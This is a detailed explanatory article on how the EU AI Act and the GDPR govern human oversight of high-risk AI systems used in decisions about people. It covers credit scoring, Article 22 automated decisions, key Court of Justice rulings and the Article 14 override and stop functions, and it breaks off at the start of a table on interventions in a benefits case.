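# Human oversight and data minimisation under the EU AI Act and the GDPR

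## The two laws, who they bind and when they apply

Two European Union regulations govern AI systems that help make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare benefit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018 and covers most handling of information about people, with or without AI. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its strictest requirements are for "high-risk" AI systems, and one of them is that people must be able to monitor the system in use and intervene in it. These requirements start to apply on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

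The AI Act is mainly product-safety law. It regulates AI systems much as older EU laws regulate lifts or medical devices. Before selling a product, the maker must ensure that it meets set requirements and document that it does, and authorities can order a defective product off the market. The GDPR protects a fundamental right, the protection of personal data under Article 8 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its duties apply for as long as anyone uses the data, and the people concerned can enforce their rights in court. The AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights, but this difference explains why its rules are organised around the AI system, while the GDPR's are organised around the person.

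Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU data protection law applies to any personal data processed in connection with the Act, and the Act "shall not affect" the GDPR. The paragraph's current wording comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI omnibus. This rule leaves unaffected Article 4a, on the use of sensitive data for bias checks, and Article 59, on the reuse of personal data in regulatory sandboxes, which are test environments under an authority's supervision. Outside those two provisions, a firm that satisfies the AI Act must still satisfy the GDPR in full. Recital 63 of the AI Act states that classifying a system as high-risk does not make its use lawful under other legislation.

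### Roles under the two laws

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. It may also adapt after deployment, but does not have to. Inference is the main test. A model that has learned from past loans which applicants tend to default meets the definition, but a lending scorecard does not if staff wrote every rule by hand and the computer only adds up the points. Older statistical scorecards are harder to classify because the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some uses of established methods such as logistic regression.

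The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes.

The GDPR has its own roles, which concern the processing of personal data. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A credit score is personal data. A file that replaces a customer's name with a number usually is too, because the bank can look the number up. The controller decides why and how personal data are processed. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions.

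Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring tool from a software company to assess applicants for consumer loans. The software company is the provider. The bank is the deployer because it uses the tool under its authority. It is also the controller because it decides to score applicants and chooses which of their data to use. The loan officer who reads the scores is neither deployer nor controller, since the officer acts for the bank.

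The software company's position under the GDPR depends on what it does with the applicants' data:

- If it hosts the tool and scores applicants on the bank's instructions, it is a processor.
- If it also uses the applicants' data to improve its own products, for its own purposes, it is a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis.
- If the tool runs on the bank's computers and the company never sees the data, it has no GDPR role for those applicants, although it may have been the controller of the data on which it trained the model.

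A bank that builds the tool itself and puts it into service under its own name is provider, deployer and controller at once.

Under Article 25(1), a bank that starts as a deployer becomes a provider if it does any of three things. The first is putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the resulting duties differently. The second is substantially modifying a high-risk system, which means changing it in a way that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Retraining the model on data about the bank's own customers can count as a substantial modification, unless the software company planned for it in its assessment. The third is giving a system a new, high-risk purpose, for instance by setting up a general-purpose chatbot to rate loan applicants.

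The AI omnibus set out what the original provider must then do. The original provider stops being the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new one by supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A bank that repurposes a chatbot against such a term would have all the provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the information it needs to meet them. Article 25 is part of the high-risk rules, so these changes of role take legal effect only when those rules apply.

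Both laws can apply to organisations outside the EU. The AI Act covers providers anywhere in the world that place systems on the EU market, and providers and deployers outside the EU whose system's output is used inside it. An American software company that sells its scoring tool to a Spanish bank is therefore a provider under the Act. The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU, and organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

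### Two routes to high-risk status

Article 6 of the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk either because of the product it belongs to or because of its intended use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) follow the same division.

The product route has two conditions. The AI system must be a product covered by the EU legislation listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must require a third-party conformity assessment. AI in robot-assisted surgery is a typical case. The AI omnibus narrowed this route. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A product also does not qualify if it needs third-party assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

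The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices and toys. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the high-risk requirements are to be introduced through each sector's own legislation. The omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

For decisions about people, the more important route to high-risk status is a system's intended use. A system qualifies as high-risk if that use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas. Several of the examples below come from the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*.

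| Annex III area | Example |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification of people by their faces |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or electricity supply |
| Education and vocational training | Scoring of exams |
| Employment, management of workers and access to self-employment | Sorting of job applicants' CVs |
| Essential private and public services | Credit scoring; eligibility for benefits |
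| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Examining asylum or visa applications |
| Administration of justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge to research and apply the law |

Annex III lists specific uses within each broad area. Under essential services, it lists systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons but exempts those that detect financial fraud. The bank's consumer-loan tool is therefore on the list, but its fraud filter and any tool that scores only companies are not.

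Article 6(3) exempts listed systems from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare a human assessment. The provider must document that conclusion before marketing the system and register the system in an EU database. The exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. Credit scoring of individuals is profiling, so the bank's tool stays high-risk.

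The Commission published its draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems on 19 May 2026, after the AI Act's deadline of 2 February. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that the consultation closed on 23 July, with business groups objecting that the draft would classify too many systems as high-risk, including general-purpose AI. No final version appears to have been published by early December, though Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised one by the end of the year. Even the final text will not bind the courts. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high-risk AI systems* (2026) points out that authoritative interpretation rests with the Court of Justice of the European Union. A provider can use the draft as a good indication of how authorities will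 read Article 6, but should keep its own written reasons for each classification.

### The timetable after the AI omnibus

Under the original AI Act, the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I products. Technical standards and national authorities were both late, so the EU's legislators adopted the AI omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the duties of providers and deployers. These sections include the rules on human oversight, data quality, logs and the fundamental rights impact assessment.

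| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2018 | The GDPR, in full |
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: definitions, the original prohibitions and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: most remaining provisions, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | AI Act: new prohibitions on AI that generates non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
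| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk rules for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk rules for Annex I products |

The bank must already comply with the GDPR in full, the AI Act's prohibitions and a modest duty to support AI literacy among the staff who work with its AI systems. The AI Act's rules on overseeing the credit-scoring tool will apply a year from now. A separate Commission proposal of November 2025 would amend the GDPR, but it does not change anyone's duties unless it is adopted.

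Under Article 111(2), the AI Act applies to a high-risk system that was placed on the market or put into service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to Recital 39 of the AI omnibus, if the first unit of a given type and model reached the EU market before that date, later units of the same design share its exemption. If the software company lawfully sells its first copy in November 2027, it could go on selling identical copies in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements.

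That gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design alone. The scope of the exemption is less certain, because the "type and model" test appears in a recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding as an article is. Neither text settles whether routine retraining is a significant change of design. Credit models need regular updates as the economy changes, so many scoring tools may lose the exemption within a few years.

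Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows one further deadline, in December 2030, which Article 111(1) sets for AI components of the EU's large-scale border and security databases. The GDPR has no comparable exemption for older systems, so a scoring tool from 2015 must comply with it now.

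### Enforcement and maximum fines

Independent data protection authorities in each member state enforce the GDPR. They can investigate, order an organisation to stop processing and impose fines, and the European Data Protection Board coordinates them. Under Article 83, the maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the basic principles, including data minimisation, and of individuals' rights, including those on automated decisions. For breaches of most organisational duties, such as the duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment, the maximum is €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher. People who suffer damage can also claim compensation.

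National market surveillance authorities, the kind of body that also polices unsafe products, are the main enforcers of the AI Act. For a bank's credit-scoring tool, the authority will normally be the national financial supervisor. A bank may therefore answer to that supervisor for human oversight of the tool and to the data protection authority for how it handles applicants' data.

The AI Office, a body within the European Commission, supervises some systems in place of the national authorities. Under the AI omnibus, it has exclusive competence over AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from its corporate group, and over AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include Annex I products in the first category and certain systems that financial institutions provide. The AI Office supervises deployers only if they are also the provider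 or belong to the same group. For example, if the maker of a large language model sells a credit-scoring tool built on that model, the AI Office supervises the maker, while the bank that uses the tool stays under its national supervisor.

The AI Act's highest fines, for prohibited practices, are up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (see also Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*). Article 99 sets a maximum of €15 million or 3% for breaches of the main duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information. The limit is whichever amount is higher for large firms, and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. For the two lesser tiers, the omnibus extends the lower limit to slightly larger firms called "small mid-caps". Under both laws, member states decide whether and how far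 public authorities can be fined.

For a large bank, the maximum fine is higher for collecting too much data about loan applicants (4%) than for failing to oversee the scoring tool (3%), and only the first breach can lead to a fine today. If the same conduct breaks both laws, Article 99(7) requires the AI Act authority to take account of fines that other authorities have already imposed.

Article 99(4) does not list Article 27, which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, so for most deployers the penalty for skipping that assessment depends on national law. The AI Office, by contrast, can fine the operators it supervises up to the €15 million or 3% ceiling for breaching any applicable provision. It can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force compliance.

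Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, but much of the national administrative structure was still not in place in the summer of 2026. According to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had by then notified the Commission of a definitive single point of contact, while Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain were awaiting final national decisions.

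## When the GDPR treats a decision as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a computer makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. It gives everyone the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The AI Act's rules on human oversight will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so Article 22 is for now the main general rule in EU law that keeps humans involved in such decisions.

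### The elements of Article 22

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, automated processing alone produced it, and its effects are serious enough. A practice that does not meet all three conditions falls outside Article 22 but must still comply with the rest of the GDPR.

The GDPR does not define "decision". Recital 71 gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Favourable outcomes also count, such as the automatic approval of a loan. How far the term extends is unsettled. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), finalised on 17 September 2026, leave open the possibility that an online platform makes an Article 22 decision when its software chooses which content to show a user, notably if the choice can have serious consequences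 for that person.

Whether the GDPR treats a decision as automated does not depend on the technique used. The data protection authorities' main guidance on Article 22 is the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (WP251), which the EDPB's predecessor revised in February 2018 and the EDPB later endorsed. Its examples of automated decision-making include a speeding fine based purely on evidence from a speed camera. Article 22 therefore also covers a lending scorecard with rules written by hand if a lender uses it to refuse applicants without human involvement, although the AI Act does not cover such a scorecard.

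A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's legal rights or status. WP251 gives the examples of denying housing benefit, cancelling a contract and refusing entry at a border. Nobody has a general legal right to a loan, so refusing one usually counts as a similarly significant effect instead. WP251 puts decisions about credit, jobs, health services and university admission in this group. Most targeted advertising does not have a similarly significant effect, but it may if the advertiser uses what it knows about people's vulnerabilities, for example by showing ads for high-interest loans to people in financial difficulty.

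Procedures with several stages are harder to classify. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, its software rejects 9,500 and recruiters read the remaining 500. Although the recruiters choose whom to hire, each of the 9,500 rejected applicants has received a solely automated decision. Similarly, if a bank's software approves good applications and sends doubtful ones to a loan officer, the software's approvals are solely automated, but the officer's decisions are not, as long as the officer really makes them.

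### The exceptions and the safeguards

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three cases:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception covers only decisions that are "necessary". According to WP251, a decision is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists. In 2023, the Court of Justice took a similarly strict view of necessity under Article 6(1)(b) in *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), holding that processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract, with no workable, less intrusive alternative. A bank that relies on the exception therefore has to explain why a loan officer could not decide. Its argument is reasonable if the customer asked for an instant loan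 at midnight, but weak for a mortgage that takes three weeks to arrange.

Consent is also difficult to rely on, because it must be freely given and an applicant who has no other way to get a loan has little choice. A bank that relies on consent should offer a human assessment to applicants who do not consent.

For decisions under the contract and consent exceptions, Article 22(3) requires the controller to provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. WP251 adds that the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the person supplies. If a statute authorises the decision, the statute must contain the safeguards. In all three cases, Article 22(4) further restricts the use of special-category data, such as data on health or ethnic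 origin.

Human intervention under Article 22(3) comes after the decision, so the decision still counts as automated. A bank that refuses applicants automatically and lets them appeal to an employee still needs one of the exceptions. Only human involvement before the decision takes effect can place the decision outside Article 22.

### Meaningful human involvement

A decision can be based "solely" on automated processing under Article 22 even if a human contributes to it. Under WP251, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful, not a token gesture, and comes from someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. An employee who routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result does not meet this standard, a point that also mattered in the Dutch litigation over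 Uber's dismissal of drivers.

A bank's lending decisions are solely automated if a loan officer must confirm whatever the scoring tool recommends, but not if the officer reads the applicant's file, knows what the score leaves out and can grant a loan against the tool's recommendation. Most arrangements fall between these two. An officer may have the formal power to disagree but only two minutes for each file, or may see the score but none of the data behind it. WP251 sets no minimum review time or rate of disagreement, but it tells controllers to record in their data protection impact assessment (DPIA) how far people are involved and at what stage, so a bank should be able to describe the officer's role before anyone complains.

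A system that meets the oversight requirements in Article 14 of the AI Act will not automatically pass this test. The tool may allow an officer to disregard its score, but whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on how the officer uses that option.

### A prohibition or a right to object

For years lawyers disagreed over whether Article 22 is a prohibition or a right that people have to invoke. If it is a prohibition, a bank needs an exception before it makes any automated lending decision. If people have to invoke it, the bank could automate all its lending and bring in a human only for customers who objected.

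The wording favours the second view. Article 22 uses the word "right" and is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object, whereas the parallel rule for the police in Directive (EU) 2016/680 requires member states to prohibit such decisions. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni defended this reading in 2021. WP251 took the opposite position, partly because recital 71 states that such decisions "should be allowed" in the listed cases, which implies that they are otherwise prohibited. The exception for explicit consent would also make little sense if automated decisions were already allowed for anyone who did not object. In practice, many people would be unable to object because they never learn that a computer decided their case.

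The Court of Justice settled in its December 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21) that Article 22(1) lays down a prohibition in principle, which can be breached even if the person affected has not invoked it.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

The *SCHUFA* case began when a lender refused a loan to a person whom the judgment calls OQ. The lender had received negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that calculates the probability that someone will repay. OQ asked SCHUFA for details. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that the lenders, its customers, made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA, and OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice.

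The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, perform or end a contract with the person. It read "decision" broadly enough to cover a probability value. The score was clearly the product of profiling. Its effects were significant because the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led lenders to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

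The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA to explain its scoring. The lender would have to explain the score but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden court to examine whether a German provision on scoring could authorise the practice under Article 22(2).

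After *SCHUFA*, a credit bureau cannot rely on the fact that a person at the bank makes the final decision. It has to know how its customers use its scores, and it may need its own exception. The court did not define how much reliance is "strong". It is enough if a poor score leads to refusal in almost all cases, but it is unclear whether a score that decides half of them would also qualify.

It is also debatable how far the ruling extends to a bank that calculates its own scores. The same controller then runs the model and makes the final decision, so the gap that worried the Court does not arise. On a broad reading, the bank's score would be a decision whenever its officers rely heavily on it, while on a narrower reading, the only test would be whether the officers' involvement is meaningful. In practice the two readings will often give the same answer, because an officer who follows the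 score in almost every case will struggle to show real influence on the result. They give different answers when officers examine each file properly but tend to agree with a good model. The narrower reading seems better in such cases, because under the broad one the same human review would count for less if the model were more accurate.

### How people must review passenger-data matches

The Court of Justice gave its most detailed account of human review in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022. The case concerns the Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, not Article 22, and arose when a Belgian human rights organisation challenged the national law implementing the directive. Under the directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit, whose software compares the data with police databases and pre-set criteria to find travellers who may be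 involved in terrorism or serious crime. Staff must review each match by non-automated means, and authorities may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based on the automated result alone.

The error rate was high. Figures from the European Commission showed that in 2018 and 2019 at least five out of every six people whom the software had flagged proved, on human review, to be incorrect matches. The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly, and it treated the human review as an essential safeguard. Its requirements for that review were specific:

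- Member states must lay down clear and precise rules to guide the staff who review matches.
- The staff need objective criteria for checking whether a match really points to someone who may be involved in serious crime, and whether the automated processing was non-discriminatory.
- The unit must document the reviews so that it and others can check their lawfulness.
- If the human and the automated result conflict, the authorities must give preference to the human one.

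The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention. It reasoned that if a system is opaque, it may be impossible to work out why it flagged a traveller, which could deprive that person of an effective remedy in court. This restriction applies to the pre-set criteria under the PNR Directive and is not a general ban on machine learning.

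None of this binds a bank directly, but the judgment makes WP251's rather abstract idea of meaningful involvement more concrete. A court assessing a loan officer's work could reasonably ask similar questions: what instructions the officer had, what the officer could check, and whether any record of the check exists.

### The right to an explanation

To contest an automated decision, a person needs to know how it was made. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and to information about the decisions' significance and likely consequences. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025.

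A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found the customer not creditworthy enough. An Austrian court held that the bureau had not explained the assessment properly, but the customer could not get that ruling enforced. The Vienna court handling enforcement asked the Court of Justice what the bureau had to disclose.

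According to the Court, the controller must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. Providing an algorithm or a long description of every computational step would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. It may be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. For example, a bank could say that it would have granted the loan if the applicant's monthly income had been €300 higher, if that is true of its model.

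A controller cannot refuse access merely because the information is a trade secret. It must submit the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or the court, which then balances the interests case by case. National law may not automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved.

Article 86 of the AI Act creates a second right to an explanation. It does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it covers decisions that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR may not cover.

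| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | At least solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects that rest on the output of an Annex III high-risk system, even if a person decides |
| Further condition | None | The person considers the effect on health, safety or fundamental rights adverse |
| Who must explain | Controller | Deployer |
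| Content | The logic involved, the significance and the likely consequences | The AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |
| Application | Since 25 May 2018 | Formally since 2 August 2026, but see below |

Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The AI omnibus postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The right therefore formally applies already, but it concerns high-risk systems, and the article that defines them will not apply to Annex III until 2 December 2027. The right probably has no practical effect before then, though a deployer can avoid the dispute by answering requests now.

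The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives consumers more specific rights when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, even if a person takes the decision. They can ask the lender for an explanation, give their view and request a review. Article 86 of the AI Act may therefore add little for loans covered by the directive, whose national rules were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

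### The proposed change to Article 22

The Commission's GDPR omnibus proposal of November 2025 would replace the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The proposed wording appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). Article 22 currently gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The new text would instead allow such decisions only in the three existing cases. The contract exception would apply even if a human could take the decision. The safeguards in Article 22(3) would not change.

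Business groups welcomed the change, saying it would increase legal certainty. Their best argument is that a human could make almost any decision about a contract, so an exception that is unavailable whenever a human could decide would hardly ever apply.

Trade unions and civil society saw the proposal as a loss of protection. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the current rule as a general ban that the Commission wants to abandon. The digital rights network EDRi objects in *Beyond Simplification* that a prohibition with exceptions would become a permission with conditions. It expects that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention could become a formality.

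The move from "prohibition" to "permission" matters less than this debate suggests, because a rule that allows something only in three cases still forbids it in all others. The change to the contract exception would have much larger effects. A bank could automate all its consumer lending without asking for consent or explaining why its loan officers could not decide, and rejected applicants would have to request human intervention afterwards.

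The Council, which represents the member states' governments, deleted the change from its compromise text of 20 February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the deletion. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April, explains that the Presidency later reinstated an amendment to Article 22 in a weaker form. The weaker version leaves the prohibition, the reference to a right and the three exceptions as they stand. The clarification that a contract can justify an automated decision even if a human could have made it moved to recital 38.

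This compromise gives banks an argument but not a firm rule, because recitals are not binding. A court might use recital 38 to relax the necessity test, or it might hold that "necessary" means what it meant before. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticised the Council's approach to the whole package on similar grounds, arguing that it trims the statute, "fattens the recitals" and leaves regulators more power to interpret the law. That criticism is fair for Article 22, although anyone who wants to keep the current prohibition will see the result as an advantage.

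In a Council of the EU note of 1 June 2026, the Presidency reported convergence on most of the GDPR provisions and did not list Article 22 among the open issues. The April approach therefore probably survived in the negotiating mandate that the member states' ambassadors agreed on 21 October. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the mandate (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

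Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament, so the text on Article 22 could still change in either direction. The heads of state and government had called for agreement on all pending omnibus packages by the end of 2026, but this one will almost certainly miss that target. Until a new text applies, controllers must follow Article 22 in its 2018 wording, as the Court of Justice interpreted it in *SCHUFA*.

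## Override, stop and other oversight functions the AI Act requires

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts which decisions a controller may leave to a machine. Article 14 of the AI Act applies earlier, at the design stage, and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them in use and intervene. Even careful officials at a benefits agency cannot correct an error if the agency's software has no function for doing so.

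The AI omnibus postponed Article 14 along with other high-risk rules, so providers do not have to comply with it until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The omnibus did not change the article's wording. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the law as at 27 July 2026, shows no amendments.

### Oversight as a control on remaining risk

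Under Article 14(1), a provider must design and develop a high-risk system so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with the help of suitable interface tools. Natural persons are human beings, so a second AI system that checks the first can support an overseer but cannot replace one. The duty concerns the period of use, so testing before launch does not count as this kind of oversight, however thorough it is. Oversight must also be effective, so showing warnings that nobody can act on is not enough.

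Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must consider both the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use that the provider did not intend but could expect, given how people behave. For example, if a system only suggests which benefit claims to check again, officials with a backlog may well start treating its suggestions as findings of fraud.

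Article 14(2) directs human oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, accuracy and cybersecurity. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes Article 14 as a way to reduce the residual risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate. Article 9 similarly requires the provider first to eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, and then to control those that remain.

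If a provider discovers that its benefits system sometimes merges the records of two people with the same name and date of birth, it must fix the matching if it can, rather than rely on officials to watch for the error. Oversight is meant for errors that the provider could not eliminate through design, such as a wrong result for a claimant whose circumstances are unlike anything in the training data.

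Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their least demanding standard requires a person to take over when the system fails. A more demanding standard requires the person to detect faulty outputs, and the most demanding requires the person and system together to perform better than either could alone. Article 14 does not require that joint improvement, so a provider can comply even if its system would be slightly more accurate without human intervention, as long as the oversight reduces the relevant risks.

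### Built-in measures and measures for the deployer

Under Article 14(3), oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A system that changes benefit payments by itself needs stronger measures than one that drafts a recommendation for an official. Context matters because the same calculation error does more harm in a rent subsidy than in a bus fare discount.

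The provider can build oversight measures into the system before marketing it, when technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In a benefits system, a built-in measure might hold back every proposed cut until an official confirms it. A measure for the deployer might limit how many cuts one official reviews in a day.

The provider has to identify both types before it markets the system. Article 13 requires it to describe them in the instructions for use, which is how the agency learns what it must do. The agency also has its own duties under Article 26, including assigning competent overseers.

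Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), summarises the division of duties in a non-binding guide to Article 14, in which the provider supplies the oversight measures and the deployer implements them. Some built-in measures, however, work without any action by the deployer. For example, under the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a system should, where appropriate, have "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" and should respond to its human operator. A benefits system could have a fixed rule against reducing a payment by more than 10% without an official's approval, whatever its model calculates.

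In practice, a provider can seldom leave all oversight to the deployer, though the phrase "either one or both" might suggest otherwise, because the deployer cannot add a stop function or an override field to software it does not control. Measures of the second type must also be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". If a provider tells deployers to have a senior official spend an hour on every claim, and no agency has the staff for that, the provider has not specified a usable measure.

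### The five abilities of an overseer

Article 14(4) lists five things the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider must make them possible, but whether overseers do them depends largely on the deployer.

Overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to detect anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance. They therefore need a display of how the system is working and documentation of where it is and isn't reliable. AESIA gives the example of a system that proposes financial aid for families. The officials in charge should see, in plain language, whether the system follows the aid policy, how accurately it predicts hardship and whether similar families receive similar results. Technicians need the same information in technical form. AESIA notes that such interfaces for AI systems are usually still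 at an early stage of development.

Individual files are not enough for this purpose, because an official who sees one reduced payment cannot tell that the system has begun to reduce payments to single parents twice as often as last year. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which people correct single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people look at results over days or weeks and may have the system retrained. They add a third layer, compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties. A benefits system needs to show figures on groups of cases as well as individual cases, and preferably alert officials when those figures leave their normal range.

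**Awareness of automation bias.** The system must help overseers remain aware that they may rely on it too much, especially if people use its advice to make decisions. The Act prescribes no particular function for this. A provider could show overseers the evidence before the recommendation, or display how often the system has been wrong in similar cases. A single warning in the manual is a weak way to meet this duty, because overseers must "remain" aware. AESIA also suggests a test mode that deliberately makes mistakes. The Act requires only awareness, however, and an overseer who knows about automation bias can still be subject to it.

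Overseers must be able to **interpret the output** correctly, so the system should at least make clear what a number stands for. Suppose a benefits system gives a claimant a fraud score of 80. This could mean an 80% probability of undeclared income, or that the claimant scored higher than 80% of all claimants. If 2% of claimants have undeclared income and all of them are in the top fifth of scores, nine out of ten people in that top fifth have no undeclared income, so an official who mistakes the ranking for a probability will suspect far too many people.

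AESIA recommends explanations that move from the general to the particular, use language suited to the reader, and show which facts would have led to a different result. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example, so it does not require any particular technique. AESIA also wants the aid system to explain its results to families. That may help the agency answer requests for an explanation under the GDPR or Article 86 of the AI Act, but Article 14 covers only what overseers need.

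Overseers must be able to decline to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output, "in any particular situation". A setting that turns the AI on or off for the whole agency is therefore insufficient. The official overseeing a case needs a way to finish it without the AI, which is impossible if the software requires a score before a file can be closed. Officials will also rarely use an override that takes four screens and a supervisor's signature when accepting the output takes one click.

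The people overseeing the system must be able to **intervene in its operation or stop it**. They can intervene without stopping it completely, for example by excluding one type of claim or switching the system from automatic decisions to recommendations. A complete stop requires a stop button "or a similar procedure", so a physical button is not compulsory. The procedure must halt the system in a safe state, which the provider has to work out in advance.

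### Four interventions in one benefits case

The AI Act does not define "disregard", "override" or "reverse". Their ordinary meanings differ, and the differences matter in practice once a system has acted.

Suppose an agency's system recalculates housing benefit every month and changes the payments itself. On 1 March it wrongly treats a one-off payment of back wages as regular income and cuts a claimant's benefit from €600 to €150. It also records a debt of €450 for a supposed overpayment in February. The agency pays €150 on 5 March. An official notices the mistake on 10 March.

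| Intervention | What the official does | Effect for the claimant |
|---|---|---|
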